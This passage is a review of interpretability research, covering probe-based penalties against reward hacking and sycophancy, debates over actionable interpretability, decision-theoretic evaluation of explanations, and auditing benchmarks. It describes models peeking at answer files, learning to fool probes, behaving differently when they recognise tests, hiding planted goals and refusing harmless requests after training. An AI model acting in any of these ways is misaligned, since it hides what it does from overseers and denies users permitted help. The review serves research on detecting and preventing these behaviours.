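where s is the number of standard deviations by which the probe's highest reading in that run exceeded the average of a group of 32 runs. (They reduced the 0.4 when rewards within a group varied little.) Suppose that one run peeks at the file and solves the puzzle at once, with s = 1.5, while another solves it without peeking on the second attempt, with s = −0.5. Their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9 before the penalty, and 0.4 and 1.1 after it, so training now favours the run that didn't peek.

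Ordinary training raised the share of runs in which the model peeked from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Using a random direction in place of the probe didn't prevent this. With the real probe, peeking almost disappeared, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. On chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which were not part of the training, the ordinarily trained model peeked 99% of the time, and the models trained with the probe peeked at most 0.4% of the time.

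The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could earn full reward without peeking by noticing this pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the model stopped opening the file, but not that it became better at the arithmetic.

The experiment also lacks the baseline that a developer would try first, which is to subtract a penalty whenever the record of opened files shows that the model opened the file. Fel and colleagues used such information only to discard the attempts in which the model had opened it, and this prevented cheating in only one of three training runs. But *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to stop reward hacking in coding tasks, found that penalties work better than discarding the offending attempts. Without a test of a penalty based on the record, we can't tell whether the result came from the probe or from the penalty.

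The sycophancy experiment is stronger evidence for internal methods, because the training data contained nothing obvious to penalise. Developers often train a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. Earlier research had found that this training made the open model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, which here means that it more often changed its answer to a factual question when the user said the answer was wrong. Yet a language model that judged the training pairs found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, and more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones.

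Fel and colleagues estimated a direction v for sycophancy and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ × average of (slope along v × activation along v)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the slope is how fast the model's preference between two replies changes as its activations move along v. The penalty is zero if the preference doesn't depend on v, so the model can still represent sycophancy as long as it doesn't use that representation to choose between replies.

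With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was about as sycophantic after preference training as before, and it kept nearly all of the gains on six benchmarks. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Changing the prompts during training or penalising individual replies worked no better than slowing the training down, which reduces both the sycophancy and the gains. The penalty also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. Several other versions of the penalty failed, so a developer would have to find the right one by testing.

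Training with an internal reward can reduce harmful replies more than training with an external judge, but it can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Fel and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward based entirely on an internal direction for harmfulness. On Mistral, the smaller model, this reduced the harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01, while training on preferences from an external judge reduced it only to 0.25. The researchers also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous and that they hadn't used to select the model. The share Mistral answered fell from 91% to 67% with the internal reward but stayed at 91% with the external judge. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which understates the change for Mistral.

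### Can a model learn to satisfy the probe?

Some researchers think that nobody should train on such signals, because the model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. The developer would then have lost the means of detecting it. Goodfire's essay on its plans, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, accepts that naive versions of the method fail in this way.

The naive way to train against a probe is to let training adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's reading. The easiest way to lower it may be to move the activations away from the probe's direction, which doesn't require any change in what the model writes. Goodfire instead takes the reading first and treats it as a fixed reward, so training can only make texts with low readings more likely. A further safeguard is to take the reading from a frozen model that reads the same text. Its activations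 for a given text never change, so the trained model can lower the reading only by writing something different.

The results mostly support this. In the puzzle experiment, the naive version stopped the model from peeking but reduced the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, where 50% is guessing. With the safer versions, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In a long naive run against harmful replies, the original probe ended up rating harmful replies as less harmful than safe ones.

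Text can still fool a frozen model. When Fel and colleagues continued the training against harmful replies for much longer, the models began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen model rated as harmless. An accurate probe may also make a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that identified correct solutions almost perfectly in a 500-million-parameter model. The model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

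Goodfire's other answer is that when one probe can no longer detect a concept, another usually can. In the experiments on language models, training a new linear probe restored most or all of the lost accuracy. But in some image classifiers and toy networks, no linear probe could detect the concept. As a simplified example, let u be the unwanted concept and c a useful one, each independently equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the network stores c and the product p = u × c. Whatever the value of u, both c and p are 1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so a linear probe can't reliably tell the two values of u apart. The network can still recover u, as can a probe that multiplies activations, because p × c = u.

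This answer works best for behaviour that researchers can also observe in another way. Fel and colleagues recorded when the model opened the file, so they could tell that the peeking had stopped without trusting the probe. A developer who relies on a probe because the behaviour leaves no such record can't make that check. Training a new probe also requires new labelled examples. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers had the trained model read old transcripts of cheating by the original model. That shows whether the trained model still represents the old way of cheating, but the model might represent a new way of cheating differently.

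The Goodfire essay suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This helps only if the tools don't fail together. In the naive runs against harmful replies, the training probe read layer 19, but the original probes at other layers from about layer 6 onwards also lost accuracy, so just testing at a different layer would not have been independent enough.

### Wins, ties and costs

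| Task | Simple alternative | Result for internal methods | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards a topic | Prompting | Lose | Strong steering makes the model follow instructions less |
| Detect a known concept | A language model or word counts | Probes tie or win narrowly, and SAEs lose to probes | Labelled examples for each concept |
| Catch cheating that leaves a record | Text search or log | Tie at best | The probe can fail as the model changes |
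| Keep preference training from adding sycophancy | Filtering the data | Win | Several versions of the penalty failed |
| Make replies less harmful | Training with an external judge | Less harm but more refusals | Loss of harmless answers |

Labelled examples of ordinary concepts are cheap. By Wu and colleagues' figures, the 144 examples for an AxBench concept cost less than a cent. Examples of rare behaviour are harder to collect, because somebody first has to catch the model doing it. SAEs could save effort when nobody knows which concept to look for. In an early example, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs, using chest X-rays in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. A language model labelled what each of 120 SAE features highlighted in the images and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the disease, without being told which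 images contained drains. Penalising the classifier for relying on those features raised accuracy on the worst-served group of patients from 33% to at least 56%, the level achieved by training on balanced data. But each group in the test had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

A probe takes almost no compute, but some internal methods need a second model to read every training run. In one version of the puzzle experiment, Fel and colleagues used a frozen model with 35 billion parameters to read the output of one with 9 billion. Customers of a closed model can't use internal methods, but they can write prompts.

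It is also unclear how well these methods work on the largest models. Booth reports that Goodfire has tested its training method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes easier to build. In AxBench, however, prompting improved more with the larger model than steering did. Naomi Saphra, who commented on a draft of Goodfire's paper, told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough. But she said its practical use depends partly on whether the improvements justify the effort people must put into finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

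## Should research be judged by what it enables people to do?

Comparing a steering method with prompting is fair if the researchers promised a useful method, but many interpretability researchers don't promise one. They want to know how neural networks work, and would count a correct explanation as a success even if nobody used it. Since 2025, several prominent researchers have publicly debated whether such an explanation is enough.

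### What makes research actionable

Orgad and colleagues think the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for success, and they propose actionability as the main missing one. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight, and it doesn't have to improve the model. For example, a developer might remove some of the training data, or a doctor might overrule a model's diagnosis.

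They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. They describe three combinations:

- Vague and untested: in 2021, Geva and colleagues described a transformer's MLPs as a kind of memory that can be looked up by key. This recommended no particular action, but it encouraged others to study where models store facts and how to edit them.
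- Concrete but untested: in 2025, King and colleagues used SAEs to look for interpretable features in geophysical models. Scientists could use such features to check a model before trusting its predictions, but Orgad and colleagues count this use as unproven.
- Concrete and tested: also in 2025, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and showed that human grandmasters could learn them.

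They give no example of work that is vague but well tested, presumably because nobody can test an action without first specifying it. Their companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), says that most existing work is vague and untested.

Their checklist asks researchers to:

1. define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve
2. identify who would act on the results, such as developers, doctors or policymakers
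3. propose concrete actions
4. carry out the action, where possible, and show its effects
5. test it in realistic settings, including large models
6. check that it beats standard baselines, generalises, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations

The companion post suggests replacing a goal like "we analyze attention patterns" with a question, such as why a model makes false statements about medicine and whether the answer can be used to reduce them.

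Their best argument is about incentives. Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, they complain that publication favours new methods, and they add that reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. Counting papers that only one reviewer flagged pushes it up, but people who submit to such a workshop have presumably thought about actionability more than most, so the share in the whole field could well be higher.

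### Choosing a task that gives feedback

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind took a related position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their main aim is to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging its progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where they did worse than linear probes.

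The team now recommends grounding research in a "proxy task", which researchers can measure today and which stands in for a goal they can't yet test. To choose one, they:

1. explain how the work could help with the problem they ultimately care about
2. pick a smaller goal on the way there, which the team calls a North Star
3. find a task on current models that tracks progress towards that goal
4. ask whether success on the task would really convince them that they had made progress, and choose another task if it wouldn't

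The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In the team's terms, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

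A proxy task can give misleading results. A lie detector that only detects statements like "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. An intervention can also create the behaviour it seems to reveal. If the vector subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 had contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the extra 8%. The Google DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but recommends checking for it.

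Participants may also find a shortcut. In one exercise, which the team otherwise admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it. The colleagues had access to the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Investigators could not rely on finding such documents in a real case.

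A proxy task gives objective feedback on whether a method works on that task, but researchers still have to judge whether the task matters. The team advises them to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. According to the Google DeepMind team, the Sonnet result began when his group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Setting out to maximise misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because a vector tuned for that purpose would not be evidence of how the model normally behaves. So the best-known success of the pragmatic approach came from open-ended exploration. The Google DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and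 early access to new models, where there is nearly always something interesting to find, so it needs a fixed task less than most groups do.

### How long to wait for a use

The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because it thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years. It lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to see signs of progress within two weeks. If researchers have no proxy task by the end of the period they set themselves, they may extend it once, and should then usually move on.

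Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered this question with a story about glass. Around 1600, the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, made spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed Venetian senators ships that were still hours away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw moons circling Jupiter, which was evidence that Copernicus had been right about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment, because people can now study a second example of intelligence and inspect every calculation inside it. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are.

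When a reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time, Bau agreed and changed the text, so he isn't defending aimless work. The Galileo example also shows that signs of progress can appear long before a practical use. Galileo saw Jupiter's moons change position within days, so he would have passed a two-week check for signs of progress. But astronomers didn't begin to rely on the moons' timing to work out longitude on land until the second half of the century, so a ten-year limit on usefulness would have ruled the project out.

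A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the point more generally, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change before developing them. Potts likewise lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. He argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually, and that engineers who dismiss theory are like epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. But his list includes only fields that became useful, and those that didn't are easy to forget, so it can't show how often seemingly irrelevant research becomes useful.

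A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a researcher has two years and can either pursue one deep question or try 52 two-week projects. Each short project has a 10% chance of a result worth 1 unit, while the deep question has a probability p of a breakthrough worth 100. The expected values are

short projects: 52 × 0.1 × 1 = 5.2

deep question: p × 100

The deep question is the better choice if p is above 5.2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so two reasonable researchers could estimate p at 2% and 10% and reach opposite conclusions.

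The Google DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come disproportionately from undirected work and that some of the field should do such work, though it says its members disagree about how much. It argues that researchers already favour curiosity-driven work, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. That argument depends on how many people now do each kind of work, and the team gives only its impression of those numbers.

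### What interpretability has influenced so far

If interpretability research just needs time to prove useful, older studies should have influenced other work by now. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, looked for this influence in natural language processing. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners.

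They found that other researchers read this work. A randomly chosen interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations of such work came from outside the subfield. Of the survey's respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability or analysis. Of those, 60% got research ideas from such work and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower but still possible without it. Respondents who did such research rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

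Influence on new systems was more mixed. Mosbach and colleagues examined papers that the search engine Semantic Scholar had labelled as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. Over a third of the labelled papers from other subfields proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability and analysis, 28 were not highly influenced by any such work. Without the same count for other subfields, it is unclear whether the remaining 22 are many or few.

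People on different sides of this question can use the study by Mosbach and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues, who include two of its authors, cite it as evidence that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual, and influential papers did receive most of their citations as background. But Mosbach and colleagues presented the new methods as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability research doesn't improve models.

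The study can't settle the question for research on model internals, because it also covers research on behaviour. Its examples of work that influenced new methods include datasets for measuring stereotypes and a study of the examples people put in prompts, neither of which depends on reading activations. The study also leaves out machine learning conferences and blogs, where much of the research on internals appears.

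### From induction heads to new architectures

Defenders of basic research often cite induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. Orgad and colleagues write that the discovery of these heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Potts credits induction heads with improvements in two related models, H3 and BASED.

All three build on state space models, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, the summary h changes with each new token x according to

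new h = A × old h + B × x

In a traditional state space model, A and B are the same for every token, so the model can't selectively store some tokens and ignore others. In Mamba, they depend on the current token. This helps with tasks such as continuing "a c b d e c" with "b", where the model must retrieve the token that followed the earlier "c", and that token's position varies between sequences.

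In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao tested their design on an induction task and on selective copying, in which the model has to remember certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. So the research on induction heads gave designers a useful test, and they have kept using it. *Geometric SSM* (2025) extends the induction task to cues several tokens long, which are difficult for Mamba because its selection depends only on the current token. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that one kind of state space model can solve the original task.

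Using a finding as a test is weaker evidence than Orgad and colleagues' wording suggests. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have made otherwise, and Gu and Dao might have arrived at the same design without induction heads. Selective copying also rewards a model for choosing what to remember, and researchers had been testing neural networks on similar recall tasks since at least 2014. The example does support the more modest claim that research with no application in view can quickly become useful to engineers, since Mamba appeared less than two years after the 2022 paper on induction heads.

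Interpretability has a weaker record on safety. Potts, who defends the field on almost every other point, wrote in August 2025 that he had no safety success story. He gave the example of GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt, without identifying a circuit. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. The work on Sonnet 4.5 appeared soon afterwards and is closer to what he was looking for, although the audit had no control group.

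### Is a mechanistic explanation a realistic goal?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the goal is probably out of reach because AI models are complex systems. If they are right, waiting longer won't help. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. A person can grasp an explanation about a paragraph long, but a leading model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph captured what the model does, a far simpler model should have been able to do the same job.

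Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record, including a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carried out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put less money into such work and more into representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the mechanism behind them.

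The argument from compression is convincing against explaining a model completely, but much less convincing against explaining one behaviour. A mechanic can understand a car's brakes without a description of the whole car. A partial explanation can still miss unusual cases, though. Potts replies to this kind of scepticism that biologists haven't given up on studying living things, and that neural networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

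The Google DeepMind team takes a position in between. It agrees that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, and suspects that models combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. But it thinks incomplete explanations have already been useful, for example in finding the causes of worrying behaviour. Representation engineering also has trouble with unusual cases, since it often relies on steering, which can backfire on some inputs.

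### Explanation for its own sake

Some of the disagreement is about values. Several respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey rejected its premise that interpretability should be judged by its effect on the rest of the field. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Orgad and colleagues describe Bau as arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Bau's own claim is stronger, because he would pursue questions about thinking "even if there is no practical reason to answer" them. Evidence that the research is rarely useful would count against the argument from uncertainty but not against Bau's own claim.

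Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative for the field, say that not all research has to be actionable straight away, and write that they don't disagree with Bau. But they want the field to keep track of what its insights make possible. This is reasonable for a field, but harder to apply to a single paper. A reviewer who followed the checklist would mark Galileo down on the first item because he had no practical problem to solve. Exempting all exploratory work would avoid this, but the reviewer would then have to exempt any paper whose authors called it exploratory.

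The Google DeepMind team offers a better test for such papers. It argues that even researchers who only want to understand networks should check their insights objectively, and it accepts a correct, non-trivial prediction as a proxy task. The prediction should concern something other than interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that a vector built from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature seems to represent testing. A researcher who shares Bau's aims could pass this test without promising a practical use, but papers that do promise one should have to demonstrate it.

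How much of the field's money and talent should go to each kind of work is a separate decision that depends on values and on the unknown odds of a breakthrough. Bau is closer to Orgad and colleagues on this than their titles suggest. He ranks work that expands human knowledge above both detecting deceptive models and pure curiosity, and thinks researchers don't do enough of it. As an example, he recommends Schut and colleagues' chess study, which Orgad and colleagues list among their concrete and tested successes.

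## How can the practical value of an explanation be measured?

The obvious way to test a claim that explanations are useful is to check whether people make better decisions with them. But a rise in accuracy of, say, four percentage points could be nearly all the improvement the task allowed or only a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to distinguish these cases in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Writing for a wider audience, Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that recent calls to test methods on concrete tasks will resolve little until researchers define exactly what a task is.

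### A task as a decision problem

Guo and colleagues define a task by five things. One of their examples is an auditor who has to decide whether a developer trained a model on toxic comments. For that task, the five things are:

- the possible states: the training data included toxic comments, or it didn't
- the available actions: flag the model, or don't
- the signal, which is everything the auditor sees, such as a prompt, the model's reply and some active SAE features
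- the scoring rule, which gives a score to each combination of action and state, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- the true joint distribution of signals and states, meaning how often each signal occurs together with each state

The value of information is then

value of information = best average score with the signal − best average score without it

"Best" refers to an ideal reasoner who knows the joint distribution, uses the signal to work out how likely each state is, and takes the action with the highest expected score. This reasoner can still be wrong, because the signal may not fully reveal the state, but nobody with the same signal can score higher on average. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) had already used the same standard to judge charts.

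Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Out of 100 models, 30 had toxic comments in their training data. The auditor reads a sample of each model's replies, which is either rude or polite:

| Sample of replies | Toxic training data | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | 20 models | 5 models |
| Polite | 10 models | 65 models |

Without the samples, the best strategy is to answer "no" every time, which scores 0.70. With them, an ideal reasoner answers "yes" for the models with rude samples, because 80% of those had toxic training data, and "no" for the models with polite samples, because only 13% of those did. That gives 20 + 65 = 85 correct answers, a score of 0.85. The value of information is the difference between the two scores, 0.15.

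Now suppose that real auditors score 0.74 when they see only the replies and 0.78 when they also see explanations. The shares of the possible gain that they capture are

without explanations: (0.74 − 0.70) / 0.15 = 27%

with explanations: (0.78 − 0.70) / 0.15 = 53%

The explanations added only four points of accuracy but doubled the share of the possible gain that the auditors captured. If an ideal reasoner could have scored 0.99, the same four points would have raised that share from 14% to only 28%.

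Researchers can do this calculation before they recruit anyone. If only 3 of the 100 models had toxic training data, always answering "no" would score 0.97. Even a perfect explanation could raise that score by at most 0.03, so researchers would learn very little about the explanation from a study that found no improvement.

An informative explanation can still add nothing to what people had already noticed. To check for this, Guo and colleagues first collect people's decisions without explanations. They then give those decisions to the ideal reasoner and calculate how much its score would rise if it also had the explanations. If the score would hardly rise, the explanations are unlikely to help people either.

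### Does an explanation tell an ideal reasoner anything new?

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the input x and the model's output y. They assume that the explanation z comes from a fixed calculation on those two things:

z = E(x, y)

The reasoner could do that calculation itself, so seeing z doesn't change its beliefs:

P(state | x, y, z) = P(state | x, y)

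The same beliefs lead to the same action and the same score. On this view, explanations help people only because people can't extract all the information in the input and output. Hullman concludes that the highest possible score depends on the task, not the explanation method.

The proof is correct, but its assumption doesn't fit the toxic-data audit. SAE features depend on the model's weights as well as its input and output, and the auditor is unsure about the weights. Two models can give the same polite reply to the same prompt while a feature for insults is active in only one of them.

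In the invented example, suppose this feature is active in 8 of the 10 models with polite samples and toxic training data, and in 5 of the 65 with polite samples and clean data. An ideal reasoner who saw the feature would also flag those 13 models. It would gain eight correct answers and lose five, raising its score from 0.85 to 0.88. The explanation is therefore worth 0.03 even to an ideal reasoner, provided the reasoner didn't already have the model's internals.

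A reasoner who has the weights and the SAE can compute the feature, so the claim holds again for that reasoner. But an ideal reasoner with the weights could also work out how the model would reply to every possible prompt, so its score is a poor measure of how much a tool would help an auditor who has a week. For an outside auditor who can only read a model's replies, a view of the internals can be new information.

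Guo and colleagues' audit experiment can't test the claim, because their estimation method builds it in. Long texts almost never repeat, so the researchers must group similar cases to estimate how common each state is in each group. They group the cases by explanation first and then subdivide the groups by text. The value they attribute to the text therefore already includes whatever the explanations contributed.

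The experiment used two transformers, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. Qwen3-14B, standing in for human auditors, saw a prompt and a reply and had to judge whether the reply came from the transformer trained on toxic comments. Showing it one or two SAE features brought no clear improvement, and showing it five raised its accuracy by 0.04. By the paper's estimate, three features gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the available information, so Qwen left much of it unused. However, because the experiment used only two transformers, a feature could be informative by reflecting a difference between them that had nothing to do with toxicity.

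### What explanations do for people's decisions

Studies with human participants have mostly been disappointing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled many experiments on AI-assisted decisions and, according to Guo and colleagues, found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. An average like this can hide tasks on which explanations help, and Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments to see what distinguishes those tasks.

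In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without help, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal reasoner could have extracted. Highlighting the words that mattered most to an AI classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8.

But highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points. The uncertainty ranges for random and real highlights overlap, and at most a few points of the improvement can come from highlighting the right words. The rest must have another cause, perhaps that any highlighting makes people read more carefully or trust the classifier more. Without the random condition, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the explanation. Probes need a similar control, because a probe can also score well on a random network.

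In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points, and explanations written by experts made no difference. Guo and colleagues calculate that these explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say their method would have predicted the failure, which is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and a correct forecast for a new study would be better evidence.

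### Participants who don't know the scoring rule

According to Hullman, many experiments on human decisions are almost impossible to interpret because researchers give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that each rule implies its own standard of a good decision, so researchers have to reward and evaluate participants by matching rules.

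Suppose that nobody tells the auditor in the invented audit how her answers will be scored, and she assumes that missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Even after a polite sample, the chance that the model had toxic training data is 13%. Passing it has an expected loss of 0.13 × 10 = 1.3, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.87. She therefore flags all 100 models, which is the best decision under the rule she assumed. Researchers who count correct answers would give her 0.30 and conclude that she had done much worse than someone who ignored the evidence and always said "no".

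Hullman's minimum is to tell participants the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and how common each state is. She also suggests asking for a probability as well as a decision, and scoring it with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is

score = 1 − (p − s)²

where p is the reported probability of toxic training data and s is 1 if the data were toxic and 0 if they weren't. The answers also help to locate the problem. An auditor who reports 20% after a rude sample has misread the evidence. One who reports 80% and then passes the model has read it correctly but failed to act on it.

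The experiment with Qwen doesn't meet this standard. The prompts asked whether the transformer was "toxic/harmful" and mentioned its training only as something to consider, but the score depended only on the training data. The prompts also left out the scoring rule and the share of cases that came from each transformer. Some of Qwen's shortfall may therefore come from the prompts.

### Auditing games

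In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden behaviour and ask others to find it. The findings can then be checked against a known answer, which interpretability research usually lacks. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its replies during training. Four teams with different access to the model searched for the objective, and three found it.

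The result shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about how much the model's internals contributed, because investigators could also search the training data. To measure that contribution, Marks and colleagues would have needed many more than four teams, and otherwise identical ones with and without access to the internals. People also can't repeat the same audit once they know the answer.

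AI agents can play the Marks game as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42% without any new interpretability tools.

An auditing game also needs normal models, because false alarms can't be measured without them. In January 2026, Anthropic described a test with three models that it had trained to sabotage work and two normal ones. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, had to predict which models had been trained to sabotage. Those models did not try to hide the sabotage, so even a perfect result would show only that the audit works in easy cases.

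### Which tools help an agent find hidden behaviour?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

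The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Extra tool | What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, many prompts | The target's continuations of plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
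| User sampling, many prompts | Messages that the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | Replies whose opening words the tool has chosen | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Petri | Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Replies steered towards honesty, next to normal ones | 22.3% |

The top three tools each use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and none of them reads activations. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with ordinary conversation. So the improvement came more from asking many different questions than from the technique itself.

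Training data helped indirectly. Text completion found over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, probably because a model continuing plain text tends to produce something like its training documents. User sampling worked similarly on the models that favour Anthropic researchers. When these models generated the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test next.

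Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and then trained with the milder method against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model overall, although they were useful in individual cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and in 8 with them, but it found the behaviour in 15 with either text completion or prefilling.

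An ideal reasoner could never do worse with an extra tool, because it could ignore the output. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) states this as a general fact about decision problems. But real agents can do worse. With honesty steering, for example, the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its limited effort investigating them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents overlooked good evidence. In one case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a tool's output contained nothing useful or that the agent failed to use it. A stronger agent might do better with the same tool.

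The success rates also depend on what the agent knows beforehand. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without investigating and be right 10/14, or 71%, of the time, which is higher than the success rate of any tool in the table. The list is now public, so future agents may have seen it in training. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure false alarms.

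Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of added weights that makes altered models describe their own behaviour, rather than reading activations or asking more questions. Agents that used it succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time. This is about the same as text completion, and a one-point lead is not meaningful because the two papers give different figures for some of the same tools. On a copy of the model from the Marks game, the model revealed 16 of 52 behaviours with the added weights and 2 without them. It had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. It never revealed the objective behind those behaviours.

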